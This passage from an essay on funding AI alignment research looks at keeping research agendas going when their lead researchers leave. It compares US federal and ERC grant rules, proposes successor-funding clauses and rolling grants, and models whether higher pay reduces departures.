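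Records of this kind might eventually help AI systems too. Resolution plans to collect data on how its researchers use their judgement and hopes models will learn from it, although it says nobody yet knows how to transfer that skill deliberately. Today's models could search a decision log and answer a newcomer's questions about it, but they cannot recover reasons that the champion never recorded.

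Champions may reasonably resist keeping an honest log, because it would contain doubts and embarrassing mistakes that a funder could use to justify ending the grant. A funder who wants candour should let the champion keep the log private until they leave, or share it only with the successor.

### What happens to the grant when the researcher leaves

Funders can change grant terms at almost no cost, and those terms determine who has money right after a key person leaves. American and European public funders handle this very differently.

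US federal agencies usually award a research grant to a university or other institution rather than to the scientist. Under the Uniform Guidance, the rules that cover most federal grants, the institution needs the agency's approval before it replaces key people named in the award. It also needs approval if the principal investigator, the scientist in charge, stops working on the project for more than three months or cuts their time on it by 25%. The agency can then accept a substitute or decide that the project no longer makes sense.

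These rules ensure that the funder learns of a departure, and they can keep the rest of the team employed if the institution has a good replacement, but they don't help produce one. A university whose only expert has left can nominate a colleague from a neighbouring subject, and the funder may have little basis for judging whether that person understands the research agenda.

The European Research Council instead lets a principal investigator take a grant to another eligible institution. This protects well against a bad employer, because a champion who falls out with a department can move without giving up the research, and the institution has a reason to treat the champion well. But it protects the agenda only while the champion wants to continue it. Colleagues left behind may lose their funding, which makes it harder for them to start a rival version or carry on separately.

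Neither approach helps much when a researcher moves to an AI company, which is the departure alignment funders have most reason to expect. The company doesn't need the grant and may not want to pursue the researcher's agenda. A portable grant is then of little use, while a grant held by an institution can support whoever remains. CORAL has had both kinds of funding. Two of its five sources, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, made grants to Kosoy personally rather than to the group. If she left, Appel could presumably count only on money that belonged to CORAL.

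For small agendas, a funder could combine the two. The grant would follow the champion to any nonprofit or university, but if the champion stopped working on the agenda, a named colleague would receive a year's funding to continue it or close it down properly. If that year costs $150,000 and the champion has a 14% chance of leaving in any year, the promise costs the funder an average of $21,000 a year, much less than a second salary. A year is a sensible length because most of the successful software rescues in the first study happened within that time.

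This clause helps only if somebody is able to use it. If an agenda has no second researcher, the money could pay a capable outsider to interview the departing researcher and write up the state of the work. The write-up would be useful, though much less so than a successor. There also seems to be no study of whether either set of public rules makes lines of research last longer, so the case for copying them rests on reasoning about incentives.

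### Paying the champion to stay

All these measures are meant to limit the damage if the champion leaves. A funder could instead try to make leaving less likely, without adding anyone, by offering the champion a long grant with few conditions. The champion would spend less time on applications and none on training others, and there would be no risk of diluting the agenda.

Paying champions more can increase the number of agendas that finish, but only if it persuades enough of them to stay. In the model from the previous section, a budget that would support sixteen ten-year agendas produces 3.6 finished ones without successors and 4.1 with them. Suppose that paying 30% more for each champion lowered the yearly departure rate from 0.15 to 0.10. The budget would then support about twelve agendas, and 4.5 of them would finish. If the extra pay lowered the rate only to 0.13, about 3.4 would finish,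 fewer than if the funder had left salaries alone.

More money often wouldn't keep a researcher from leaving, judging by the departures of Irving, Matolcsi, Leike and Carlsmith, none of whom gave money as the reason. But most of them already had secure jobs, and researchers who live from one small grant to the next may be easier to keep. The SRI group, for example, left neural networks when its funding ran out.

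Byrnes is the closest to a positive example. He has worked on one unusual agenda, funded by one foundation, for more than four years. That fits the idea that steady support keeps people, but he might have stayed anyway. A long grant could help Kosoy, whose two-person group, CORAL, draws on five sources in a year and has to worry about each funder's decisions. Replacing the five with one generous donor would save time but leave CORAL exposed to that donor's next change of strategy.

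No salary prevents illness or death, and a funder is unlikely to match the pay at a leading AI company. Long unconditional support can also keep someone working on an idea that has stopped producing results.

Under a rolling grant, the funder commits three years of money at the start and adds another year at each annual review, so the researcher leading an agenda has at least two years of funding ahead as long as the reviews go well. If the funder loses confidence, it stops adding years, and the researcher has two years to finish the work, find other support or train someone. In return, the researcher could agree to give six months' notice before leaving and to spend part of that time on a handover. The grant does tie up money that the funder could otherwise move to a better agenda.
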